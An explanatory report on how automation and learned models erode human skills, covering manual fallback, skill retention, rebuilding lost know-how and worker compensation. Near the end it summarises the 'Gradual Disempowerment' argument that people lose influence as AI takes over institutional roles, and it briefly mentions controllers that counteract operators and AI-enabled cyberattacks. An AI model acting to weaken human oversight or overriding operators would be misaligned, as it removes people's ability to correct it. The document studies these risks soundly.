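Automation that profits an employer does not always raise total output. Suppose a specialist produces 100 and the firm keeps 50 after paying her. A machine that produces 65 and costs 5 to run would leave the firm with 60, so the firm gains by replacing her even though output falls. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms target automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

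### Consent, pay and collective agreements

Hollywood actors have already bargained over how studios use recordings of them. Ajunwa cites five background actors who told NPR that they felt they had little choice when studios scanned their bodies. According to Cullen and colleagues, the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won contract terms in 2023 that bar studios from using film recordings to train AI avatars without consent. Actors may find such terms easier to enforce than most employees would, because viewers can recognise an actor's face but nobody can tell which call-centre agent a chatbot's reply came from.

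Ajunwa proposes three ways to compensate workers more widely. The law could treat their data as a stake in the automated system and return part of the gains to them, or let them license the data to firms. It could also require firms that automate with workers' data to pay into a fund for a guaranteed income. The first two require valuing each worker's contribution, which is difficult because removing one person's records may hardly change the model. A fund avoids that calculation, but the people whose skill was most useful would get no more than anyone else.

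*Position* (2025), a paper on AI safety and the future of work, recommends collective licensing under copyright, so that developers pay for the data they train on. This could help freelance writers and artists, but an employee whose employer owns the copyright has no rights to license.

Acemoglu and colleagues want legal protection for expertise itself. They argue that few employees would willingly train an apprentice designed to replace them, yet companies ask for much the same thing when they train models on their staff's expert work. They think people should get something when a model learns to compete with them, though they don't regard all AI training as theft. They propose supporting workers' ownership of their capabilities, but leave open who would hold the right and what it would cover. If Cullen and colleagues are right about competition between sellers, a right that each worker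 holds alone could still leave wages lower than before.

Unions can also bargain over how a company uses AI and what happens to staff afterwards. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes a partnership that Microsoft and the American union federation AFL-CIO announced in 2023, partly to bring workers' expertise into AI development. It also describes Singapore's Company Training Committees, in which employers and unions plan retraining together. A government grant has covered up to 70% of eligible costs. One transport company and its union used their committee to prepare staff for electric and autonomous buses, linking the training to redesigned jobs and pay. The paper recommends tracking whether workers finish the training, get a new job in the company and earn more, rather than judging such schemes by enrolment numbers.

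## Can people take over when the learned system stops?

People can take over when a learned system stops, but only if somebody has kept the manual controls working and the staff in practice. A bus driver who retrains to supervise an autonomous bus will probably have to drive it when the software fails, and by then she may not have driven for months. A manual fallback is people's ability to run an operation by hand when its automated system is unavailable or wrong. Most of the evidence about manual fallbacks comes from ordinary automation, which has a much longer record of failures than learned models.

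### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* how automation can make an operator's job harder. Designers who consider people unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't automate. The operator watches the machine and steps in when something goes wrong, so she still has to do the hardest part of the job but no longer gets the daily practice that prepared her for it.

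An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes the process swing around the target. After years of only monitoring, the experienced operator may control the process like a beginner. She may be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from her own corrections. Something has usually gone wrong by the time she takes over, so she needs more skill than on an ordinary day.

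An operator who takes over also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Operators who controlled plants by hand often arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but there is no time for this in an emergency. The controller may also have hidden the problem. If it opens a valve slightly further each hour to make up for a leak, the readings look normal until the valve is fully open.

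Asking operators to watch more carefully doesn't solve the problem. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Making them write down the readings helps little, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

The first people to supervise automated plants had run them by hand, and Bainbridge warned that later generations would lack that skill. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

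### What airline pilots remember

Airline pilots have relied on automation for decades, so they are a good group to study for fading skills. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, and all had trained thoroughly in flying by hand. Only two still practised, at least sometimes, with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that tells the pilot how to steer) off. None practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer.

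The pilots had kept most of their skill at handling the aircraft. On the approach to land, they missed at most 3 of 48 assigned speeds in either hand-flown condition, and never strayed far from an assigned altitude. They had more trouble in the busy minutes after abandoning a landing, when they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of those conditions.

Navigation was much worse. Without the flight computer, only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and abandoned landing with no significant error. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing, six did not fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

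The researchers also disabled the warning system and introduced faults. When an altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, and all five left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots flew close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning, and half the group set it off at least four times. A similar fault contributed to the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. It crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

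An experiment published in 1971 found the same difference in pilots who stopped flying for four months. They could still handle the controls but had become much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of their position. Similarly, a plant operator might still adjust a valve smoothly but struggle to work out which one to adjust.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier test results for the same pilots, so they could not measure how much skill each had lost, and some may never have been good at diagnosing strange readings. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). This suggests that following the computer's work closely may help to preserve the skill, but the evidence is weak because the study had only 16 volunteers. Pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling readings at their airline did no better than the others,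 perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures.

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked airlines to let pilots practise flying by hand when the workload is low, and Europe's aviation regulator gave similar advice. In 2022 the FAA recommended that airlines adopt policies on when pilots should fly by hand. Such practice mainly exercises the skill that the pilots in the simulator had kept, and it does little to maintain navigation skills if the computer still plots the route.

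### Two attacks that forced companies back to hand control

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. They used the companies' own control software to open circuit breakers at substations. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, attributes the attack to Russian state hackers.

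The companies could not close the breakers again from the control room. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) explains that the attackers had wiped workstations and overwritten the software in devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators could not have sent commands even from a repaired control room. The attackers also flooded at least one company's call centre with thousands of calls, so customers could not report outages.

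Staff therefore travelled to the substations, switched the equipment from automatic to manual and closed the breakers by hand. According to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, they restored power to everyone within three to six hours. They could do this because the substations still had controls that worked without the central software, as OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university lecture notes, points out. The companies also had enough field staff to reach the sites and keep operating them. More than two months later, workers were still operating breakers by hand because devices at 16 substations would not respond to remote commands, according to a Wired article reposted by Low (2016).

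The same article warned that many American grid control systems had no manual backup, so workers there might take much longer to restore power. SANS thought that utilities with more automation might be unable to restore large parts of their networks manually.

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees, had to work by hand for longer. In March 2019, ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, spread through thousands of its computers. The company refused to pay, isolated its plants from the network and told them to carry on by hand where they could. Its smelters kept running, which mattered because molten aluminium sets solid if a smelter stops for too long. But the plants that shape metal into products such as window frames made only about half their usual output in the first days.

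Staff worked from paper orders, and some retired employees came back to show their colleagues how to run production lines the old way. Other lines stopped. Production largely recovered within weeks, but some office systems took longer, and the company postponed its quarterly results until June. By then the attack had cost it roughly £45 million.

The Ukrainian crews had a simpler job, because a breaker is either open or closed. Hydro's workers had to control machinery and find out what each customer had ordered. But in both cases, people were replacing software whose task they understood. If a learned controller has found its own way of running the process, as the one at Yokkaichi did, operators who take over have to fall back on an older and perhaps less efficient method.

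### Twenty operators, seven years later

Hydro could still call on people who remembered the old methods. A plant can lose such people without anyone deciding to let the skill go. Suppose it installs a learned controller when it has 20 operators who can all run the process by hand. Each year 10% of the operators leave, and their replacements learn only to supervise the controller. After t years, the number who can still take over is

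20 × 0.9ᵗ

That is 18 after one year and about ten after seven. The plant still employs 20 operators, so its staffing figures show no shortage.

Some shifts can be short of qualified operators even while the plant still has several. Suppose four operators are on duty at a time and running the plant by hand takes two. If managers assign shifts at random, 29% of shifts will have fewer than two qualified operators by the seventh year. This rises to 75% after 14 years, when only about five qualified operators remain. Managers can reduce the shortfall by spreading qualified operators across the shifts, provided they know who is qualified.

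The calculation assumes that everyone who stays keeps the skill. If another 5% of the remaining qualified operators lose it each year, then after seven years fewer than seven are left instead of about ten.

Training two newcomers a year to run the plant by hand would keep the number of qualified people at 20. If the plant trained only one a year, the number would fall towards ten and settle there, because at that level one person leaves each year and one newcomer qualifies. Waiting makes the training harder to provide, because the people who could teach it are leaving.

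### What a fallback needs

Qualified operators can do little without equipment they can work by hand and enough time to use it.

| Requirement | Main cost | How its absence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Hand controls and separate gauges | Buying and maintaining equipment that is normally idle | A crew reaches a valve and finds no way to turn it |
| Written procedures | Revising them after every change to the plant | The instructions describe old equipment, or are stored on the server that has failed |
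| Enough qualified people | Wages and months of training in a skill they seldom use | Managers phone the same two people every time |
| Regular drills | Lost output, overtime or a simulator | Operators hesitate to switch off a controller they distrust |
| A slower safe mode | Spare capacity, and less output while it lasts | The plant can only run at full speed or stop |
| A tested point of handover | Engineering time and planned switchovers | The operator gets control with seconds to spare |

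The handover point depends on how long an operator needs to understand the situation. Suppose the liquid in a tank is rising by 1 percentage point a minute and the safety system will shut the plant down at 90%. If the controller hands over at 88%, the operator has two minutes. If drills show that she needs ten, it has to hand over by 80%. Engineers can't work out the handover point from the controller alone. Drills may also understate the time needed, because an operator who is expecting a test will probably respond faster than one on an ordinary night shift.

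A controller may also counteract the operator's actions, because of a fault or because someone has taken it over. CISA advises companies to rehearse running or shutting down their processes with a control system that is assumed to be counteracting them. The operator therefore needs a way to disconnect the controller that does not depend on the controller's software, and gauges that an attacker can't falsify through that software.

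Working out how much practice people need is an old problem. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, notes that soldiers have to stay ready for some tasks they may never perform for real. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift, or giving them a simulator where this is impractical. A simple simulator can teach how a plant generally behaves, but learning to react quickly and accurately takes a realistic one. Nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so she recommended that training include general ways of approaching unfamiliar problems.

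Keeping aircraft on the ground is a simple safe mode, but even when it works, it leaves passengers without a service. On 13 November 2026, the FAA stopped departures across the United States after an update to the network connecting its air traffic control system caused a computer crash. FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* describes the order as a precaution. It lasted about five hours, according to CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026). PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026) reports that airlines were still cancelling flights the next day and that the total was in the thousands.

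In September 2025, a cyberattack disabled check-in software at several European airports, including Brussels and Heathrow. Staff kept a reduced service going by checking in passengers by hand. This was too slow for a normal timetable, and Brussels asked airlines to cancel about half of one day's departures. Jaguar Land Rover, a British carmaker, had no comparable way to keep producing after an attack that month, and its factories stood idle for about five weeks.

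### Who is required to keep one

Shipping has some of the clearest rules. An international safety convention requires crews on most large ships to practise emergency steering at least every three months. In the drill, someone steers from the compartment that houses the steering machinery while keeping in contact with the bridge. Instructions for the changeover must be displayed in both places. This one short exercise covers most of the table above.

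US airlines must train pilots in simulators to fly by hand with unreliable airspeed readings. US nuclear plants must have a manual way to start their main protective systems, and their licensed operators receive continuing training and take yearly operating tests.

Other rules require less than the ability to take over a system's work. The organisations that run the North American transmission grid must test each year that they can operate without their main control centre, but they can use a second set of computers to do so. US chemical plants that handle large amounts of dangerous substances need written procedures for emergency shutdown and refresher training at least every three years, but they don't have to show that people could keep making the product by hand. Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, people overseeing such a system will have to be able to interrupt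 it, which is different from being able to do its work.

These limits are reasonable where stopping is safe, since society doesn't need every factory to run through a software failure. They are harder to defend where people depend on the service. If a city's water plant can shut down safely but can't run without its controller, the city loses its water supply when the controller fails.

### Attacks on many sites at once

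AI may make long periods of manual work more likely. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that on 5 December 2026 the FBI warned, without naming victims, of AI-enabled campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. The FBI had already described ARTEX, an automated hacking tool that attackers have used since August against organisations in energy, healthcare, manufacturing and other industries. Such tools need little human involvement, so one group can attack more targets in less time.

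SANS and E-ISAC recommend that utilities keep spare parts and arrange to borrow equipment and staff from one another. That works when one company is in trouble. If attackers disabled twenty utilities in the same week, those companies would compete for the same specialists and replacement devices, and each would have to run by hand for longer. A plant that needs two qualified people to run by hand for an afternoon may need ten to do so during a two-month recovery.

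Ordinary mistakes remain a common cause of failure. Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, lists nine large outages in six days that November, including the FAA's, and notes that reportedly none involved a cyberattack. United Airlines pilots lost access to the final weight figures they need before take-off. Anthropic's Claude models also had elevated errors, and companies that rent such a model could not repair it themselves.

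### When a backup machine is safer

Keeping people in practice costs money, and it wouldn't help with some failures. Bainbridge accepted that only a reliable automatic response will do when a process can become dangerous within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. Automatic shutdown is also the obvious choice where stopping is simple and cheap. A relay that closes a valve every time the pressure passes a limit is more reliable than an operator who last controlled the process four years ago.

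Speed matters in computer security too. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that the FBI wants organisations to contain AI-driven attacks automatically but keep human sign-off on payments. Disconnecting a computer by mistake is usually easy to reverse, while money sent to a thief may be impossible to recover.

The case for a backup machine depends on its failing separately from the main one. Suppose the backup fails on its own only once in every 1,000 times the plant needs it, but 5% of the main controller's failures come from something that disables both, such as a faulty update. The backup then lets the plant down in about 5% of failures:

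0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

On her own, an out-of-practice operator who fails one time in ten would do worse than the backup. But if she steps in when the backup has also failed, and her mistakes are unrelated to the machines' faults, she and the machines all fail only about 0.5% of the time. Perfecting the backup in other respects would not achieve this, because most of the remaining risk comes from the cause of failure it shares with the learned system.

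Backups can also cause failures. Workday, a payroll and personnel software company, had such a failure on the day of the FAA's ground stop. Services at its disaster recovery site unexpectedly wrote to its live databases, which made the data inconsistent.

The case for backup machines is therefore strongest for fast failures that engineers have foreseen, especially if the backup is simple and shares little with the system it protects. A second copy of the same learned model would have the same faults. An ordinary control loop might work as a backup, but not at Yokkaichi, where such loops had already proved inadequate. In an aircraft or a smelter, where stopping can be a disaster, someone still has to deal with the failures that nobody foresaw. A good backup gives that person even fewer chances to practise, so her failure rate may rise above one in ten.

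## Can a system be corrected or rebuilt when only the model holds the know-how?

People can usually correct a system whose know-how exists only in a model if its results are quick to measure and nobody disputes them. This is much harder when results are slow, rare or a matter of opinion, because someone then has to know what the right answer would have been. Rebuilding a lost skill is harder still, and even laboratories with good documents have spent years on it. Both jobs demand more than an emergency takeover, in which an operator only has to keep the plant running until the system returns.

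### Correcting a grain dryer

Suppose a learned controller has run the dryer at a grain store for ten years, and the operators it learned from have left. Local farmers switch to a new maize variety whose kernels crack if they dry too fast.

Someone has to notice a problem before anyone can correct it. A sensor measures moisture as the grain leaves the dryer, so software can catch an overly wet load within minutes. But a mill may not report cracked kernels for months, and complaints may be rare. Suppose the store dries 500 loads a season, and one load in 500 has always come back cracked. If the new variety doubles that rate, the store should expect two complaints a season instead of one. But even at the old rate it would get two or more in about 26% of seasons, so it could take years to be sure that anything was wrong. An experienced operator might feel on the first afternoon that a handful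 of the grain was brittle.

Engineers looking for the cause can test which readings the controller relies on, but grain variety was never one of them. If the store recorded the variety of each load, a statistical search might find the connection. Otherwise somebody has to think of it, most likely someone who has handled both kinds of grain.

Measurements help least in deciding what the controller should do instead. Slower drying cracks fewer kernels but leaves more lorries of wet grain waiting in the yard. Whole kernels matter more to a breakfast cereal mill than to an ethanol plant, which grinds them up. Managers and customers can set the priorities, but they need either someone who can tell them how slowly to dry the grain or a season of trials to find out.

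Changing the model is mostly engineers' work. They can retrain it, change its reward, or leave it as it is and add a separate rule that limits the air temperature. The separate rule is the easiest change to understand and reverse. Retraining requires examples of good settings for the new variety, either from someone who can dry it well or from trial loads.

The engineers also have to check that the correction broke nothing else, because the same weights handle old and new varieties, and training on one can worsen performance on the other. They might replay old logs and find 40 loads for which the corrected controller would choose a different setting. The logs show how the old settings turned out but not how the new ones would have. A good simulator could predict that, but without one the engineers have to ask someone who knows grain drying or dry some grain at the new settings and see how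 it turns out.

The store could therefore correct moisture errors almost entirely by experiment, but it would badly need its old operators to deal with the cracks. A company can rehire such people only while some are still available. Ford did so, and its veterans then reprogrammed its AI tools.

### The AI skill trap

Operators' corrections are also the next model's training data. Suppose the controller chooses bad settings for 10 of every 100 loads, and an experienced operator corrects 9 of them. The log then contains 99 good settings and one bad one. An operator who has only watched the controller might correct just 3, leaving 7 bad settings in the log that look as if a person had approved them.

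*The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) presents an economic model of this feedback. Each worker in the model tries to choose the best action as conditions drift over time. Every year she decides how much of her work to hand to an AI that has learned from everybody's recorded actions. Handing work over improves her performance now, but she learns only a quarter as much from it as from work she does herself.

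Cai measures skill by how precisely a worker can judge current conditions. With the paper's figures, rounded, it changes each year by the rule

1 ÷ next year's skill = 0.895 ÷ (skill + learning) + 0.0078

The two constants allow for knowledge going out of date. A beginner starts with a skill of 13.5. If she does all the work herself, her learning is 1 and her skill reaches 14.4 after a year. If she leaves it all to the AI, her learning is 0.25 and her skill reaches 13.7. Learning also rises with skill. A worker who never delegates eventually reaches 29.6, while one who always delegates reaches about 16.4.

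A tipping point lies between these levels, at about 25.5 when new workers arrive with varied skills. Workers above it find practice worthwhile and move towards the top level, while those below it gain so much from the AI today that they keep delegating. By the same rule, an expert whose employer made her hand over everything would fall from 29.6 to about 25.3 in two years, and would then have little reason to go back to practising.

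Her choice also affects everyone else's AI. When she delegates a decision, her recorded action mostly repeats what the AI had already learned, so it adds very little to the shared data. She has no reason to consider this effect, because her records are a tiny part of the total. If all new workers start as beginners, 88% of the work goes to the AI, average skill falls from 25.4 to 16.8, and the quality of the shared data falls by about half. A planner who could set everyone's AI use would cut the AI's share of the work to 39%, but would still leave some workers in the trap because they could not rebuild their skill within a career.

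These results depend on the assumption that the AI improves mainly from workers' recorded actions. Cai gives the AI's own new information a precision of 0.08, compared with 1 for a beginner's. The penalty for delegating is also uncertain. Cai bases it on short experiments with students and programmers and cites the Polish colonoscopy study in support, but the later Norwegian trial detected no lasting harm. In one of the student experiments, a version of ChatGPT that withheld direct answers did not impair learning.

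### What would break the loop

An AI that learns directly from results can avoid this problem, because a properly dried load is useful evidence no matter who chose the setting. Cai accepts that the mechanism is weaker where outcomes are objective, and lists games, formal mathematics and protein structure as areas where AI can improve by itself. The list should probably be longer, since the Yokkaichi controller learned in a simulator and some robots learn from their own pooled attempts. The argument is stronger for legal analysis and clinical assessment, where results arrive late and people have to judge them.

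Employers can also pay for expert data that ordinary work no longer produces, as Bridgewater did when its investors labelled documents. A hospital could set aside some cases each week for doctors to decide before they see the model's answer. This would provide new training data, a check on the model and practice for the doctors, though some work would be slower.

Whether employers will pay to keep such people is unclear. *Labor, Despite AI* (Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that employers have good reason to. In its economic model, workers stay valuable because firms need data from their own workers, and long-run unemployment remains below 6.5% even if the cost of adopting AI falls by 90%. The paper also links American tax records to a business survey, and finds that after a firm adopted AI, wages grew 2–3% faster for the workers most exposed to it than for their colleagues.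 But exposed workers lost out at firms that were shrinking, and the adoptions studied took place in 2021 and 2022, before today's language models.

Wang and Wong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, also assume that AI learns from workers, but their model predicts a 23% fall in employment alongside a threefold rise in productivity. They favour subsidising jobs at risk. Neither forecast shows what happens to skill, because a worker can keep her job but spend her time approving an AI's answers.

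### A laser that no one could build from articles

If a skill has been lost, people have to rebuild it from what remains, which is often documents. These may contain too little to work from, as the TEA laser shows. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced the laser's spread from the Canadian defence laboratory that announced it in 1970. Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from journal articles and unpublished reports alone. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or hired someone who had worked at such a laboratory.

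Some of the gaps were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article contained "never enough to enable anyone else to do it." Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

The builders also did not fully understand their own device. One had four conflicting theories of how it worked. A laboratory with a working laser gave others the equations for its electrodes and the impression that the shape had to be very exact. One group found the electrodes impossible to make. Another filed them roughly to shape, an American group used aluminium banister rail, and both of these lasers worked. The success of another laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people at the time thought insignificant. If these builders had written an archive, it would have included strict requirements for the electrodes and omitted the transformer's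 inductance.

Collins accepted that someone might build a laser without personal contact by reinventing it. A British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with one design. People rebuilding a system can succeed in the same way, but they have to do research instead of following instructions.

People rebuilding a skill also need to know when they have succeeded. This was easy with the laser, whose beam could make a laboratory wall smoke, as Collins told Physics Today. It was much harder with early gravitational-wave detectors, because scientists disagreed about whether a working detector should have found anything. A team that rebuilds a lost skill of judgement may have the same difficulty, because no expert survives to say whether its decisions are as good as the old ones.

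### Copying the atomic bomb

*Knowing Machines* includes a study by MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of how much nuclear weapons design depends on tacit knowledge. The first plan for Los Alamos, which designed the original atomic bombs, provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. The physics was well understood, but the physicists had greatly underestimated the engineering.

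The Soviet Union tried to copy one of the American bombs from a detailed description by Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and Soviet spy at Los Alamos. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the copy took four years, slightly longer than the original had taken. Soviet scientists had to repeat the calculations and experiments. Britain, which had sent more than 20 people to Los Alamos, hoped to avoid redoing the work but needed five years.

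Tacit knowledge does not account for all of these delays, because both countries also had to build an industry to produce plutonium. But MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories, who described a craft that took years to learn. One estimated that fully training a designer took ten years. Another had tried to put the knowledge into a classified textbook and failed because it was "too dynamic". Some designers were resisting a nuclear test ban at the time, which gave them a reason to stress how much they relied on experience.

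MacKenzie gives three reasons not to exaggerate the difficulty of starting again. People know that a bomb is possible, they can learn relevant skills in related industries such as nuclear power, and a crude weapon might need much less expertise. The first two would also apply to a company that had lost a skill. It would know that the job could be done, and its competitors or suppliers might employ people who could do part of it.

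### The missing impurity in Fogbank

Fogbank is a classified material used in some American nuclear warheads. The government decided in the early 1990s to stop making it and dismantle the plant. In 2000 it chose to restart production for the W76 warhead, but by then it had lost nearly all its institutional knowledge of the material, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. Successful production did not resume until spring 2008.

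The rebuilders' newer process for cleaning one of the ingredients removed a substance that gave Fogbank an impurity it needed, according to Historic Mysteries, a popular history website. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* also identifies the impurity as the main point of a 2009 Los Alamos article on the episode. Once scientists understood the impurity's role, they could control it, which the original makers had not known to do.

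Two government agencies disagreed about what had been lost. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that the National Nuclear Security Administration had kept few records and that almost all its experts had retired or left. In its reply, which appears in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the nuclear agency denied having forgotten the recipe but admitted that the departures had made the work harder. Both accounts could be partly right, since a recipe may include everything its writers thought important and still omit something essential.

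### Would a surviving model have helped?

A model trained on the old plant's records could have helped only if someone had measured the impurity. Even then, if every batch had contained about the same amount, the model could not have learned what happened without it. Given readings from a batch made with the cleaner ingredient, it might well have predicted good Fogbank. Records of working lasers would have a similar gap if every builder had used short leads. Records of failed batches and of lasers that gave no beam would be more informative, but people are less likely to keep them.

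The weapons laboratories' simulation programs, which they call codes, were a kind of surviving model. Physicists write the codes by hand, so these are not learned models, but the physicists adjust some of the numbers to match past tests. One estimate from the laboratories was that the codes explained 95% of the physics at best, and sometimes only half. The United States stopped nuclear testing for three years from 1958, so there were no tests to expose the codes' errors. Some senior staff also left, which meant fewer experienced people to doubt the codes. Former staff told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the people who remained came to trust the codes too much. A test after the pause showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons.

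A learned model still has advantages over paper files. Engineers can query it about thousands of cases, copy it, and train a successor on its answers, a method called distillation. If all the staff at Yokkaichi left, a new team could study the controller's actions on its simulator, as the chess grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves. But a successor trained by distillation will tend to repeat the first model's mistakes, and it learns nothing that the original records left out.

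Whether the weights remain useful also depends on equipment and contracts. If engineers at Kawasaki replaced one of the butadiene unit's sensors with a slower gauge, the same weights might produce worse settings. Old software may not run on new computers, and a supplier that owns the model can withdraw it.

### What to keep beside the weights

An organisation that may have to correct or rebuild a model therefore needs more than a copy of it.

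| What to keep | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Original records, including failures and manual overrides | Retraining, and finding causes that the first model missed |
| A list of sensors with their positions, units and calibration | Giving the model the kind of readings it was trained on |
| Training programs, software versions and any simulator | Running the model on new computers and testing changes |
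| Past incidents, with the reasons for each decision and any disagreement | Checking that a correction has not broken something else |
| Samples of ingredients and finished products | Measuring later what nobody thought to measure at the time |
| Written rights to the weights and data | Keeping access if the supplier closes or changes its terms |
| People who regularly do some of the work unaided | Noticing errors and deciding what the model should do |

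Physical samples are easy to overlook because a digital archive can't hold them. A chemist who has a jar of the old ingredient can look for an impurity that nobody recorded.

The organisation can test its archive by attempting a small rebuild before the experts leave. A few engineers who did not work on the original could try to reproduce one part, such as the control of a single valve, without asking their colleagues. Whenever they get stuck, an expert can fill the gap in the archive. Keeping people in practice is probably the most expensive item in the table and the most tempting to cut, since the model works just as well without them on an ordinary day.

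### Institutions that need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about whole societies. Economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to run. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, people lose the influence that came from being needed, and direct controls such as voting may weaken too. This could happen without any AI seeking power, because each company or ministry may have good reasons for replacing people.

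Caterpillar's workers slowed production during a dispute by working to rule, which meant following the official instructions and withholding the methods they normally used beyond them. If a model had learned those methods and ran the machines itself, the workers could not have slowed production this way. Managers would also have had fewer people who could tell them that the model was getting something wrong.

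A serious objection is that being needed has never guaranteed people a say. Plantation owners depended on enslaved workers, who had no control over how the plantation was run. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians compete for their votes. Laws and political rights may therefore matter more than whether an institution needs someone's labour. Dependence on insiders can also make an institution harder for the public to control. An elected minister may spend years persuading thousands of officials to apply a new policy, while engineers could update every copy of a model in a day.

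The objection weakens Kulveit and colleagues' forecast, but it assumes the minister can tell whether the updated model is doing what she asked. She can tell easily if the policy is to pay everyone a fixed benefit. If the model decides which children are at risk at home, the results may take years to appear and people will disagree about them. She would then need social workers who can still judge a case without the model.
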